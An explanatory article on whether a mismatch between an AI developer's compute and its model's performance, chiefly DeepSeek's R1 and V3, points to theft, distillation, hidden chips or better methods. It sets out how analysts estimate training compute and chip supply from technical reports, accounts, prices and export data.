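# Mismatch between an AI developer's compute and its model's performance as evidence of theft

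## The inference and the ideas it rests on

In January 2025 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released R1, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 performed nearly as well as o1, the first "reasoning" model of this kind, which the American company OpenAI had released a few months earlier. R1's reported training cost was about $6 million, a small fraction of what leading US developers spend, but that figure covered only the final training run of V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, then suffered the largest single-day loss of any company in US stock market history (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). Within days, people offered rival explanations for R1. Some credited clever engineering, and others suspected that DeepSeek had far more chips than it admitted. David Sacks, the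 White House's AI adviser at the time, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

The dispute is still open. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of training on American models' outputs on an industrial scale. They also objected that DeepSeek's famous cost figure leaves out what it spent on that data, a point that The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms and lists the US* called the sharpest in their advisory. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, quotes analysts who prefer the explanation that Chinese developers learned to get more out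 of each chip because they had few.

### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the suspicion runs like this:

1. The developer had little compute, meaning chips and time on them.
2. A model this good takes a great deal of compute.
3. So the developer took something from a rival that had more.

Premise 1 covers only the chips outsiders can find, and a developer may have others. Premise 2 generalizes from earlier models, so it may have exceptions. Even if both premises hold, the conclusion follows only if nothing except taking could have made up the difference, an assumption people seldom state. The word "something" is also vague. It could mean a copy of the rival's model, the rival's secret training methods, or a large number of the model's answers. Taking each one would be a different act and would leave different traces.

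US officials often argue in the opposite direction. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said that campaigns to harvest model outputs let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Kratsios uses the taking to explain the mismatch, whereas the inference above treats the mismatch as evidence of taking. He could be right and the inference still weak, just as flu causes fevers but a fever is poor evidence of flu in particular. American developers have also offered evidence that doesn't depend on how well the suspected companies' models perform. Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to three Chinese companies.

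### Training, weights and compute

A language model is a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without training it. DeepSeek lets anyone download the weights of R1, and several other Chinese developers publish theirs too. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret, so a thief would have to break in or get help from an insider.

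Training sets a model's weights. It begins with pre-training, in which software cuts an enormous collection of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program works out how every weight contributed to the errors and shifts each one slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. A large model goes through trillions of tokens. In post-training, the model first learns to imitate good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. R1 owed much of its skill at reasoning to reinforcement learning.

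Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Training compute is the number of these operations, which analysts count in FLOP (floating-point operations). The research organization Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

By convention, the compute count covers only the final training run that produced the released model. It omits the earlier experiments in which developers try out many recipes before committing to one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) attributes most of AI companies' compute spending to such experiments. The same is true of MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with much smaller budgets. A modest final run can therefore follow a much larger research programme, and a developer with few chips is short of compute both for finding a good recipe and for using it.

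More compute usually gives a better model because a developer can use it to add weights and to train on more tokens. More weights let the model hold more knowledge and draw finer distinctions, and more tokens give it more examples to learn from. Both increase the amount of arithmetic, since each token has to pass through the model. In reinforcement learning, extra compute allows more attempts at more problems. Returns diminish, however, and very roughly, going from one unit of compute to ten helps about as much as going from ten to a hundred, so analysts compare developers by ratios, such as "a tenfold gap", and rarely by differences.

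Epoch AI treats compute as the largest single factor in which companies can compete at the top, but the best American and Chinese models have not always been the ones with the most training compute. Epoch AI considers xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably inefficient for their size. If some developers get less performance than usual from their compute, others will get more, so an analyst should expect a few models to look surprisingly good without any wrongdoing.

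A defender of premise 2 can reply that a clever method helps a developer with less compute catch up only if rivals with more compute gain less from it. Once everyone has adopted the method, it no longer offsets a tenfold gap in compute. Epoch AI uses this reasoning to guess, with explicit uncertainty, that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot make up the whole difference.

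### Export controls and the size of the gap

Most of the suspicion concerns Chinese developers, because US policy tries to keep them short of compute. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it later tightened the rules. The main test for chips is a threshold on total processing performance, a measure of how much arithmetic a chip can do per second. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply. The H100 and H200, which belong to the same generation, exceed the threshold almost tenfold, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

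The rules work through licences, so their severity depends on how officials treat applications. In January 2026 the Trump administration stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200 and began to review applications case by case. Policy seems to have tightened again since. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, describes Washington and the US developers acting in November 2026 against smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and the harvesting of model outputs.

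The controls are meant to preserve an American lead in compute, on the theory that compute decides who leads in AI. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, testified that China's lack of advanced chips is "the central bottleneck" keeping it from overtaking the United States. A first-rate model from a Chinese company may mean that chips are getting through, or that chips matter less than policymakers assume. Someone who wants to defend both the policy and its enforcement therefore has a political reason to prefer theft as the explanation. That is a reason to examine the argument for theft closely, though it is not evidence against theft.

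The United States has far more AI compute than China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate, based on customs and production data, that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. That is a ratio of about seven to one. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by Just Security, put the shares at 74% and 14%, or a little over five to one. China's own chip production has not substantially narrowed the gap so far. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It also estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese total is uncertain, however, because smuggled chips made up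 about a third of it at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate.

National shares of compute do not show how much any one company has, and the differences between companies can be wider than those between countries. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

The two countries are much closer in performance. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. A Stanford report cited by Osmonbekov put Anthropic's top model only 2.7% ahead of DeepSeek's in early 2026. Much of the inference's appeal comes from comparing these figures with those for compute. But a sevenfold gap in compute and a seven-month lag are in different units. Whether the lag is suspiciously short depends on how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls, which the figures here do not show.

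### Two mismatches with different causes

Public argument tends to conflate two mismatches that can each occur without the other. In a supply gap, the model took more compute to train than the developer's known chips could have provided. In a performance gap, the model performs better than models of its date and training compute normally do.

In an invented example of a supply gap, outsiders know of 1,000 chips at a developer, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. Running without a break for 100 days, the chips would perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. The developer then releases a model whose size and training data imply 2.1 × 10^25 operations, six times as many. If that estimate is right, the developer may have had more chips than outsiders found or used them for longer, or someone else may have done part of the training. The last explanation would be true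 if the developer stole weights, but also if it legally built on weights that another developer had published. A new algorithm might have let the developer reach the same quality with fewer operations, but it cannot account for operations that the training did use. Better engineering can explain the gap only as far as it gets more operations per second out of each chip, up to the chip's peak speed.

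Now suppose that another developer has plenty of known chips and spends 3 × 10^24 operations on a model. The model scores 70% on a test where others of the same date and training compute score about 50%, and where 70% normally takes 3 × 10^25 operations. This is a tenfold performance gap, with no missing chips to look for. Either the developer got more from each operation or the test overstates the model's ability. Better methods, whether invented or stolen, would get more from each operation. So would training on answers from a rival's stronger model, because the compute used to make that model counts toward the rival's total. Hidden chips could contribute only indirectly, by running experiments that led to a better recipe. Stolen weights are a poor explanation, because a stolen model's compute includes all of its original training, and an analyst who measured that compute correctly would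 find the model performing about as well as expected.

The two gaps are easy to confuse because both depend on the model's training compute, and outsiders often have to rely on the developer for part of that figure. If a developer used 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model but reported only a tenth of that, it would appear to have a large performance gap. In fact, the model's performance would be ordinary for its compute, and there would be a supply gap if the developer's known chips were too few to provide that compute. Publishing the weights limits this deception because anyone can read the model's size from them, but outsiders usually still have to take the developer's word for the number of training tokens.

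By DeepSeek's account, R1 showed a performance gap, having used perhaps a tenth of o1's training compute (Epoch AI calls its figure for o1 speculative). People who suspected undeclared chips rejected that account and alleged a supply gap instead. Those who suspected that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs could accept its figures for its own training run and still think the figures left out the most important ingredient, the outputs themselves.

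Six explanations are worth keeping apart:

- Undercounted chips: the developer has more compute than outsiders have found, through legal purchases, smuggling or rental abroad.
- Better methods: the developer's own researchers found ways to get more performance from each operation.
- Distillation: the developer trained its model on the outputs of a rival's model, usually without permission.
- Tuning to benchmarks: the developer trained its model towards the standard tests, so that its scores overstate its general ability.
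- Stolen methods: the developer obtained a rival's secret knowledge of how to train a model, without the model itself.
- Stolen weights: the developer copied a rival's trained model and released it, perhaps after further training, as its own.

Several of these can be true of one model. US officials have made two different charges against DeepSeek. In February 2026 a senior official said that the company had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which are under export restriction. This would mean that DeepSeek had more compute than its legal supply suggests. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), accuses DeepSeek of using distillation to train V3 and R1, which would mean that it needed less compute than a developer working alone.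 Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calls this practice "theft via distillation". Neither charge involves copying another developer's weights.

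## Estimating training compute from the model

To find a supply gap or a performance gap, an analyst first needs the model's training compute. The model's size and the number of training tokens determine how much arithmetic the training required. The analyst can also calculate how much arithmetic the developer's chips could have performed in the time they ran. If the developer discloses enough for both calculations, the analyst can check one against the other.

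### Counting the operations

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived a rule that analysts still use to count a model's operations. As a token passes through the model, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass, which produces the prediction, costs two operations per weight. A backward pass follows. At each layer, the training program calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights, so that it can adjust them, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can continue with the layer before. Each calculation costs about as much as the forward pass, which adds four operations per weight. Training compute is therefore roughly

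C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of tokens that pass through the model during training. If the developer goes through the same text twice, D counts it twice.

Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which a router picks a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts, to process each token. For these models, N should include only the active parameters, which are those used for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, so an analyst who used the total would overestimate its training compute by a factor of about 18.

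The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more computation per token as the text gets longer. *CWM*, a 2025 report on a code-writing model, derives the missing term as 6 × S × d × L operations per token, where S is the length of the text in tokens, d is the width of the model and L is its number of layers. The term is small for short texts. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a 2025 paper by DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues, estimates that training V3 on texts of 4,096 tokens takes about 250 billion operations per token in total. The rule gives 222 billion, and attention accounts for nearly all of the difference. On texts 32 times as long, attention alone would take about 900 billion operations per token, four times the rule's estimate for the whole model. Developers usually do most of their pre-training on short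 texts, so the error there is modest, but it can be much larger in reinforcement learning, where a model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers.

The rule also fails when weights are used in more or fewer operations than usual. Some designs pass each token through the same weights several times, and each extra pass adds six operations per weight. The table that turns tokens into numbers has many weights but needs almost no arithmetic, because the model only looks up an entry. If a developer freezes part of a model and trains the rest, the frozen weights need no adjusting, so each takes four operations instead of six, or two if every layer nearer the input is frozen too.

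### Counting the chip-hours

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. Peak speed depends on the number format, because numbers with fewer bits take less work to process. Developers often disclose neither the format nor the utilization, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can.

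The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough for both methods. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the rule gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek also reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on Nvidia's H800. This is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips but the same peak speed, 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, without a pause, the chips would have performed

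2.664 million × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Dividing the estimated compute by the chips' maximum gives a utilization of about 35%, which is within the normal range. Zhao and colleagues reported 39%, and the difference again comes from attention. Including it brings the count to 250 billion operations per token and the total to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 39% of the maximum. They reported that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours.

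This agreement makes the disclosed figure credible because DeepSeek could not have chosen it freely. Anyone can count the parameters in the published weights, and the chip's peak speed is public. If DeepSeek had claimed 500,000 chip-hours for the same number of tokens, the chips would have had to run at about 185% of their 16-bit peak. V3 did much of its arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, but that would still have meant 92% utilization. The figure DeepSeek disclosed requires only about 17% of the 8-bit peak. So 2,048 chips were enough to train V3 in under two months without exceptional engineering, contrary to the objection that this was impossible.

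The check tests only the ratio of chip-hours to tokens, and DeepSeek supplied both figures. If V3 had been trained on 30 trillion tokens in 5.4 million chip-hours, DeepSeek could have reported half of each and the calculated utilization would have been the same. The check also cannot show whether DeepSeek used H800s or H100s, because both have the same peak speed. Nor can it show where the 14.8 trillion tokens came from, and some could have been a rival model's answers.

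An outsider also can't use the check to learn what other chips DeepSeek had. Zhao and colleagues describe a network that could connect up to 16,384 chips, but say "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number deployed to just over two thousand. An outsider who doubts that figure needs evidence about the company's chip stock.

### Models with secret weights

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish neither N nor D for their leading models, so analysts infer a closed model's size from the speed and price of its service. To produce a token, chips must read the active parameters from memory and perform about two operations with each one. Both steps take time and cost money, so the speed and price limit how many active parameters the model could have.

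The simplest limit on how fast a model can generate tokens is memory speed. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* calculates this limit for GLM-5, an open model from Zhipu AI. A server with eight Nvidia B200 chips can read 64 terabytes a second from memory, and GLM-5's active weights take up about 21 gigabytes when stored in 4-bit numbers, so a single user can receive at most about 3,050 tokens a second. An outsider can run the calculation backwards to estimate a model's size from its speed, but this gives only a loose upper limit. Someone who measured 100 tokens a second from such a server could conclude only that the active weights took up no more than 640 gigabytes, thirty times the true figure. Analysts therefore compare a closed model with open models of known size that run at similar speeds.

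A model's price gives a similar estimate of its size. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10^11 operations to read one token of a user's prompt, so the chip can read 2,000 tokens a second, at a cost of about $0.28 per million. If a company charges $0.28 per million tokens and doesn't lose money, its model has at most about 100 billion active parameters. If it charges $2.80, the model could be ten times larger, or the company could be making a large profit.

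Memory capacity limits total parameters, because chips have to store every expert, including the ones a given token doesn't use. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for 640 billion parameters at one byte each, with no room for anything else. Companies prefer models that fit on one server, but they can spread a model over several, as DeepSeek does with V3, which is slightly too big for one.

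Delay is harder to interpret because it also depends on the hardware. In a mixture-of-experts model, data has to travel between chips at every layer, which sets a minimum time per token. Zhao and colleagues calculate that V3 could generate at most 67 tokens a second on a network like the one DeepSeek used. On Nvidia's GB200 system, which has much faster connections, the theoretical maximum is about 1,200. An analyst who guessed the wrong hardware could mistake this eighteenfold difference for a difference in model size.

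Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* used speed and price to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, with the caveat that this could easily be off by a factor of two. Its guess was around 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which produced about 60 tokens a second and cost $15 per million output tokens.

Several ordinary practices can mislead such estimates:

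- Speculative decoding: a small add-on drafts the next tokens and the full model checks them together. DeepSeek's version makes V3 1.8 times as fast, so an analyst who didn't know about it would take V3 for a model little more than half its size.
- Batching: companies process many users' requests at once, so that a single reading of the weights serves all of them. Larger batches make tokens cheaper but slower, and the same model can look small from its price and large from its speed.
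- Low-precision arithmetic: storing weights in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the data that chips have to read. The model can run up to twice as fast and look half as big.
- Pricing strategy: a company may take a profit or sell at a loss to win customers. Epoch AI, using figures from The Information, estimates that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on compute to earn $4.5 billion of revenue in 2025. Anyone who assumed that it was breaking even would overstate its computing costs by two thirds.

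Open models can be used to test how well price and speed indicate a model's size, since their sizes are known and many companies host them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that models with similar numbers of active parameters sold at different prices, and that hosts tended to stay close to the original developer's price. Speed varied widely between hosts. If price and speed are poor guides to size even for these models, an estimate for a closed model should have a wide error range.

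*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) avoids the problem by measuring what a model has memorized. It tests how well models predict the next word of famous texts, such as scripture and classic novels, that nearly all models have seen in training. A model can memorize only a limited amount per parameter, so the results give a lower bound on its total parameter count.

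In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, asked models 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity and fitted a line relating the scores of 89 open models to their sizes. The method is often fairly close for models of known size. For example, it puts Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra at 771 billion. Extending the line to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave an estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% prediction interval of a factor of three.

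Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and got about 1.5 trillion. They found that the code had raised negative scores to zero, although Li's paper stated otherwise. This made small models look better than they were and flattened the fitted line, so a slightly higher score at the top implied a far larger model. They also removed 131 questions with ambiguous or wrong answers. Correcting the scores alone widened the prediction interval from a factor of 3.0 to 5.7. They don't vouch for 1.5 trillion either, and treat the sixfold drop as a sign that the extrapolation is fragile.

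The 6ND rule needs the number of active parameters, which even a correct total does not provide. One parameter in 11 is active in DeepSeek-V2, and one in 18 in V3. If GPT-5.5 has the same active share as V3, Li's total implies about 540 billion active parameters and the corrected total about 80 billion. The number of training tokens also has to be guessed, usually from what developers of open models disclose. With 30 trillion tokens, about twice V3's number, GPT-5.5's pre-training would have taken between about 1.5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Errors in the active share or the token count would widen this range.

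Epoch AI grades the estimates in its database by their 90% confidence intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 31. In comparisons between Chinese and American models, the American estimate is often the less certain one. Outsiders can check much of DeepSeek's figure for R1 but have to guess OpenAI's for o1, so the apparent tenfold difference could really be considerably smaller or larger.

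When little else is known, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, based on how much compute other models needed to reach similar scores. Such an estimate is useless for finding a mismatch between compute and performance, because it assumes that the model performs normally for its compute. A model that scored well because it was trained on a rival model's answers would appear to have used more compute than it did. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how compute relates to benchmark scores.

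### What the final run leaves out

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three companies' R&D compute spending went to final training runs. The estimates were 9.6% of about $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% of $141 million for MiniMax, and 12.3% of $216 million for Zhipu AI. MiniMax and Zhipu AI disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

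These percentages are rough because Denain and Wu had to assume a utilization and a price per chip-hour, and because about 40% of MiniMax's training total comes from one video model that could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. The percentages are also shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, since experiments leave chips idle more often.

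None of the three companies has published a breakdown of the rest, and the evidence on each part is incomplete. DeepSeek reports that before training V3 with 8-bit numbers, it ran experiments with the method on smaller models, including one about the size of V2, for about a trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, one run of that size takes 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4% of V3's pre-training compute, and a comparison with 16-bit training takes two such runs. These experiments tested only one of V3's several new design choices.

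Failed runs are harder to see because developers rarely announce them. DeepSeek reported that the run that produced V3 needed no restart from an earlier point, but that does not cover previous attempts the company may have abandoned.

Generating synthetic data, or training text written by a model, takes two operations per active parameter for each token, a third of what training on that token takes. If a model the size of V3 wrote a trillion tokens, it would use about 2% as many operations as V3's pre-training. The developer needs more compute if it discards most of the text, and chips also run less efficiently when generating text. DeepSeek took some of V3's reasoning examples from an R1 model, and the chip-hours it reported for training V3 do not include those used to develop that model.

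An estimate based on pre-training tokens leaves out reinforcement learning, which is part of the final run. The omission is small for V3, because all its post-training took about 5,000 chip-hours, or 0.2% of the total. Reasoning models need far more compute for reinforcement learning because they learn from many long attempts at each problem. Generating an attempt and then learning from it takes about eight operations per active parameter for each token. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of at most 20% for this step, compared with 15–35% for pre-training. Developers of the leading closed models don't disclose how much compute they use for reinforcement learning.

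Compute for the final training run can fall from one model to the next while total development compute rises. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that GPT-5 had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5 but probably took more compute to develop, as OpenAI's yearly research spending on compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion.

A company behind the leaders should be able to skip some experiments, because it can learn from publications, rumours and rivals' models which ideas work. Stolen methods would also reduce the compute needed for experiments, but an estimate of the final run's compute would not include that saving. An unusually large share of research spending on final runs might therefore be a sign of theft, though legal imitation has the same effect. MiniMax's higher share fits this pattern, but Zhipu AI's share does not. Denain and Wu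 consider three companies too few to settle the matter.

### How to read a quoted training cost

The $6 million figure that became famous with R1 comes from V3's technical report, which multiplies chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2:

| Stage of V3's training | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
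| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, so it never paid this bill. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the estimate for the same run would be $8.4 million. The report warns that its total excludes earlier research and experiments, and heise online's *DeepSeek* repeated that caveat along with SemiAnalysis' view that the real bill was much larger. If the final run made up the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as at the three companies above, the research compute behind V3 would have cost roughly $25 million to $58 million, excluding salaries.

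DeepSeek also had a reason to present itself as thrifty. Nathan Lambert, in *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* (Interconnects), advises readers to remember how important the story DeepSeek tells with its compute numbers is to the company.

The worst misreading is to compare the $5.6 million with an American company's annual budget. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's research compute for 2025 at $4.1 billion, which covers a year of experiments and several models.

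## Counting chips from disclosures, spending and supply data

To find a supply gap, an analyst also needs to know how many chips the developer had. Outsiders have to estimate this number from technical reports, company accounts, chipmakers' sales and the size of data centers. These sources mainly cover chips that developers hold or rent openly, so analysts need separate evidence for smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

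### Technical reports

A technical report sometimes gives the type of chip, the number used and the hours they ran. The hardware method then requires assuming only the chips' utilization, not their prices. But such a report covers the chips used for one model, which may be a small part of the developer's total.

Many developers disclose nothing about their training hardware. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, searched for signs of it in the description pages, papers and code of 3,876 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open models. They found no sign of the training chips for more than 40% of the models, and signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581. The Nvidia count may be too high, because the search treated a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, as strong evidence. Code can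 mention CUDA merely because the finished model runs on Nvidia chips.

The gaps are worse for Chinese chips. Ríos and colleagues found that Zhipu AI was the only well-known developer to name Huawei's Ascend chips in its training documentation. DeepSeek is widely reported to train on Ascend chips too, but doesn't mention them in its model pages or technical reports. An analyst who relied on disclosures would undercount Chinese chips. Because so many developers leave out their hardware, the omission is poor evidence that any one of them has something to hide.

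### Company accounts

MiniMax's listing documents record the cost of training and experiments as research and development, and the cost of running models for customers as cost of sales, so outsiders can separate the two. Its cloud bill for training was 4.6 times its revenue in 2024 and 2.7 times in the first nine months of 2025. According to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, the company has no training clusters of its own, so this bill should cover nearly all its training compute.

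For the year to September 2025, MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, that buys 70.5 million chip-hours. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 8,000 chip-years, or 8,000 chips running all year. If they were H800s at 25% utilization, they performed

70.5 million × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.25 ≈ 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose MiniMax had stopped all other research for 90 days and put every chip on one model. That run could have used about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, between four and five times the pre-training compute of DeepSeek-V3. The answer depends heavily on the assumed price and utilization. Denain and Wu use $1.50 to $3 an hour and 15–35% for pre-training, which gives the following range:

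| Assumptions | Chip-years | FLOP in a year | FLOP in a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 an hour, 15% utilization | 5,400 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 |
| $2 an hour, 25% utilization | 8,000 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| $1.50 an hour, 35% utilization | 10,700 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^25 |

The top and bottom rows differ almost fivefold, even before accounting for uncertainty about the type of chip. The price could also lie outside the range in the table. Subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent, which both sell cloud computing, invested in MiniMax before its listing. A supplier that owns shares in its customer may not charge the market rate.

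Renting also makes the 90-day figure a looser limit. Instead of using 8,000 chips for 90 days, a company that rents could perhaps use 24,000 for a month, if its suppliers have them free, while a company that owns only 8,000 can't. MiniMax's spending strictly limits only the year's total, but in practice only a minority of the money went to final runs, and several models shared it.

Accounts also go out of date quickly. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports R&D expenses of $296.9 million, up 139% on a year earlier, mainly because of cloud services for training. Pay for the company's entire staff came to $68.9 million, so at least $228 million of the R&D expenses went to other things, probably mostly compute. At this rate, MiniMax is spending up to three times as much on R&D compute as in the year the table covers. Anyone who judged its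 2026 models by its 2025 accounts could wrongly infer a supply gap.

Zhipu AI's accounts are harder to use because, as Denain and Wu point out, the compute figure in its listing documents covers fees to outside suppliers but not equipment the company owns. The missing amount may be modest, because ChinaTalk found that Zhipu AI's largest suppliers included hardware sellers in 2022 and 2023, but that by 2025 the top five were all cloud providers.

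An analyst who knows only a company's total R&D expenses has to guess how much went to compute. The newsletter China Innovation Watch puts Zhipu AI's compute spending in the first half of 2025 at 1.145 billion yuan, about 70% of its R&D expenses. For the first half of 2026, Zhipu AI's *Interim Results Announcement* (2026) gives R&D expenses of about $317 million. If the share stayed the same, which is uncertain, about $225 million of this went to compute.

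### Nvidia's sales and export licences

An analyst can estimate how many chips a whole country bought by taking Nvidia's revenue from the region, subtracting revenue from other products, and dividing by the price of a chip. With invented numbers, $10 billion of chip revenue at $12,500 per chip would mean 800,000 chips. Discounts and a mix of chip types can make this estimate wrong. The company that buys a chip may also be in a different country from the developer that uses it. For example, MiniMax's cloud suppliers include two companies based in Singapore. If Nvidia sold them chips, the sales might not appear under China, even if a Chinese developer did all the computing.

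Export licences set an upper limit on legal deliveries of the chip models they cover. The buyer may take fewer chips than the licence allows, or may be a cloud provider that rents them to many developers. To convert the number of licensed chips into FLOP, an analyst also needs to know the chip type. Nvidia rates the H20 at 1.48 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, about 15% of the H200's speed.

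*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reported that Nvidia had produced more than a million H20s in nine months. A million H20s have the combined peak speed of only about 150,000 H100s, but they are more useful for serving customers than that figure suggests, because the H20 has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster. Counting chips would therefore overstate how much the H20s added to China's training capacity, and counting only FLOP would understate how much they added to its capacity to run models.

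### Huawei's output

Analysts can estimate Huawei's production of Ascend chips from the supply of parts. Each chip combines one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Whichever part runs out first limits production. Suppose Huawei has two million working dies and 4.8 million memory stacks, and each chip takes two dies and eight stacks. Huawei then has enough dies for a million chips but enough memory for only 600,000, so an analyst who counted only the dies would overestimate production by two thirds.

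Memory was the bottleneck in Huawei's Ascend chip production in September 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025). Stockpiles complicate estimates of output because Huawei can finish chips this year from dies made earlier. The analyst also has to estimate the factory's yield (the share of dies that work), because chipmakers seldom publish it.

Even a reliable count of finished chips isn't enough to determine how much useful work they do. Zhipu AI reports running its models for customers on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. Several Chinese companies make AI chips, and their speeds differ, so converting this number into FLOP requires knowing which chips Zhipu AI used. The company describes the chips' limited memory capacity and bandwidth as the main technical constraint, especially for long texts. Its engineers tripled performance on the same hardware by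 rewriting the software.

*期内亏损收窄* (Lü Qian, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai on Zhipu AI's earnings call, quotes the company's board secretary, Xiao Lei, as saying that adding up cards does not directly show the supply of compute. Xiao said the important figure is the number of chips that are installed and can run reliably for long periods. The point is sound, though it is also convenient for a company facing questions about its compute reserves.

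### Buildings and power

Satellite images can show a data center's buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substation. An analyst uses these, or permits and utility records, to estimate how much power the site can draw, then divides that by the power each chip needs, including its share of servers, networking and cooling. For example, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a 100-megawatt site could power about 71,000 chips.

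This is an estimate of capacity, and a half-empty building can look the same from above as a full one. Construction may also finish months before the chips arrive. The analyst needs to know which chips are inside, since a less efficient type does less arithmetic with the same power. Images are most useful for companies that build large sites for themselves. They help little with a company like MiniMax, which rents from several suppliers, because they don't show whose model is running inside.

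### DeepSeek's 50,000 chips

Within two weeks of R1's release, Patel and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips. DeepSeek had reported using 2,048 to train V3. Tom's Hardware compared the two numbers and concluded that the larger one undermined the idea that DeepSeek had reinvented AI training at far lower cost.

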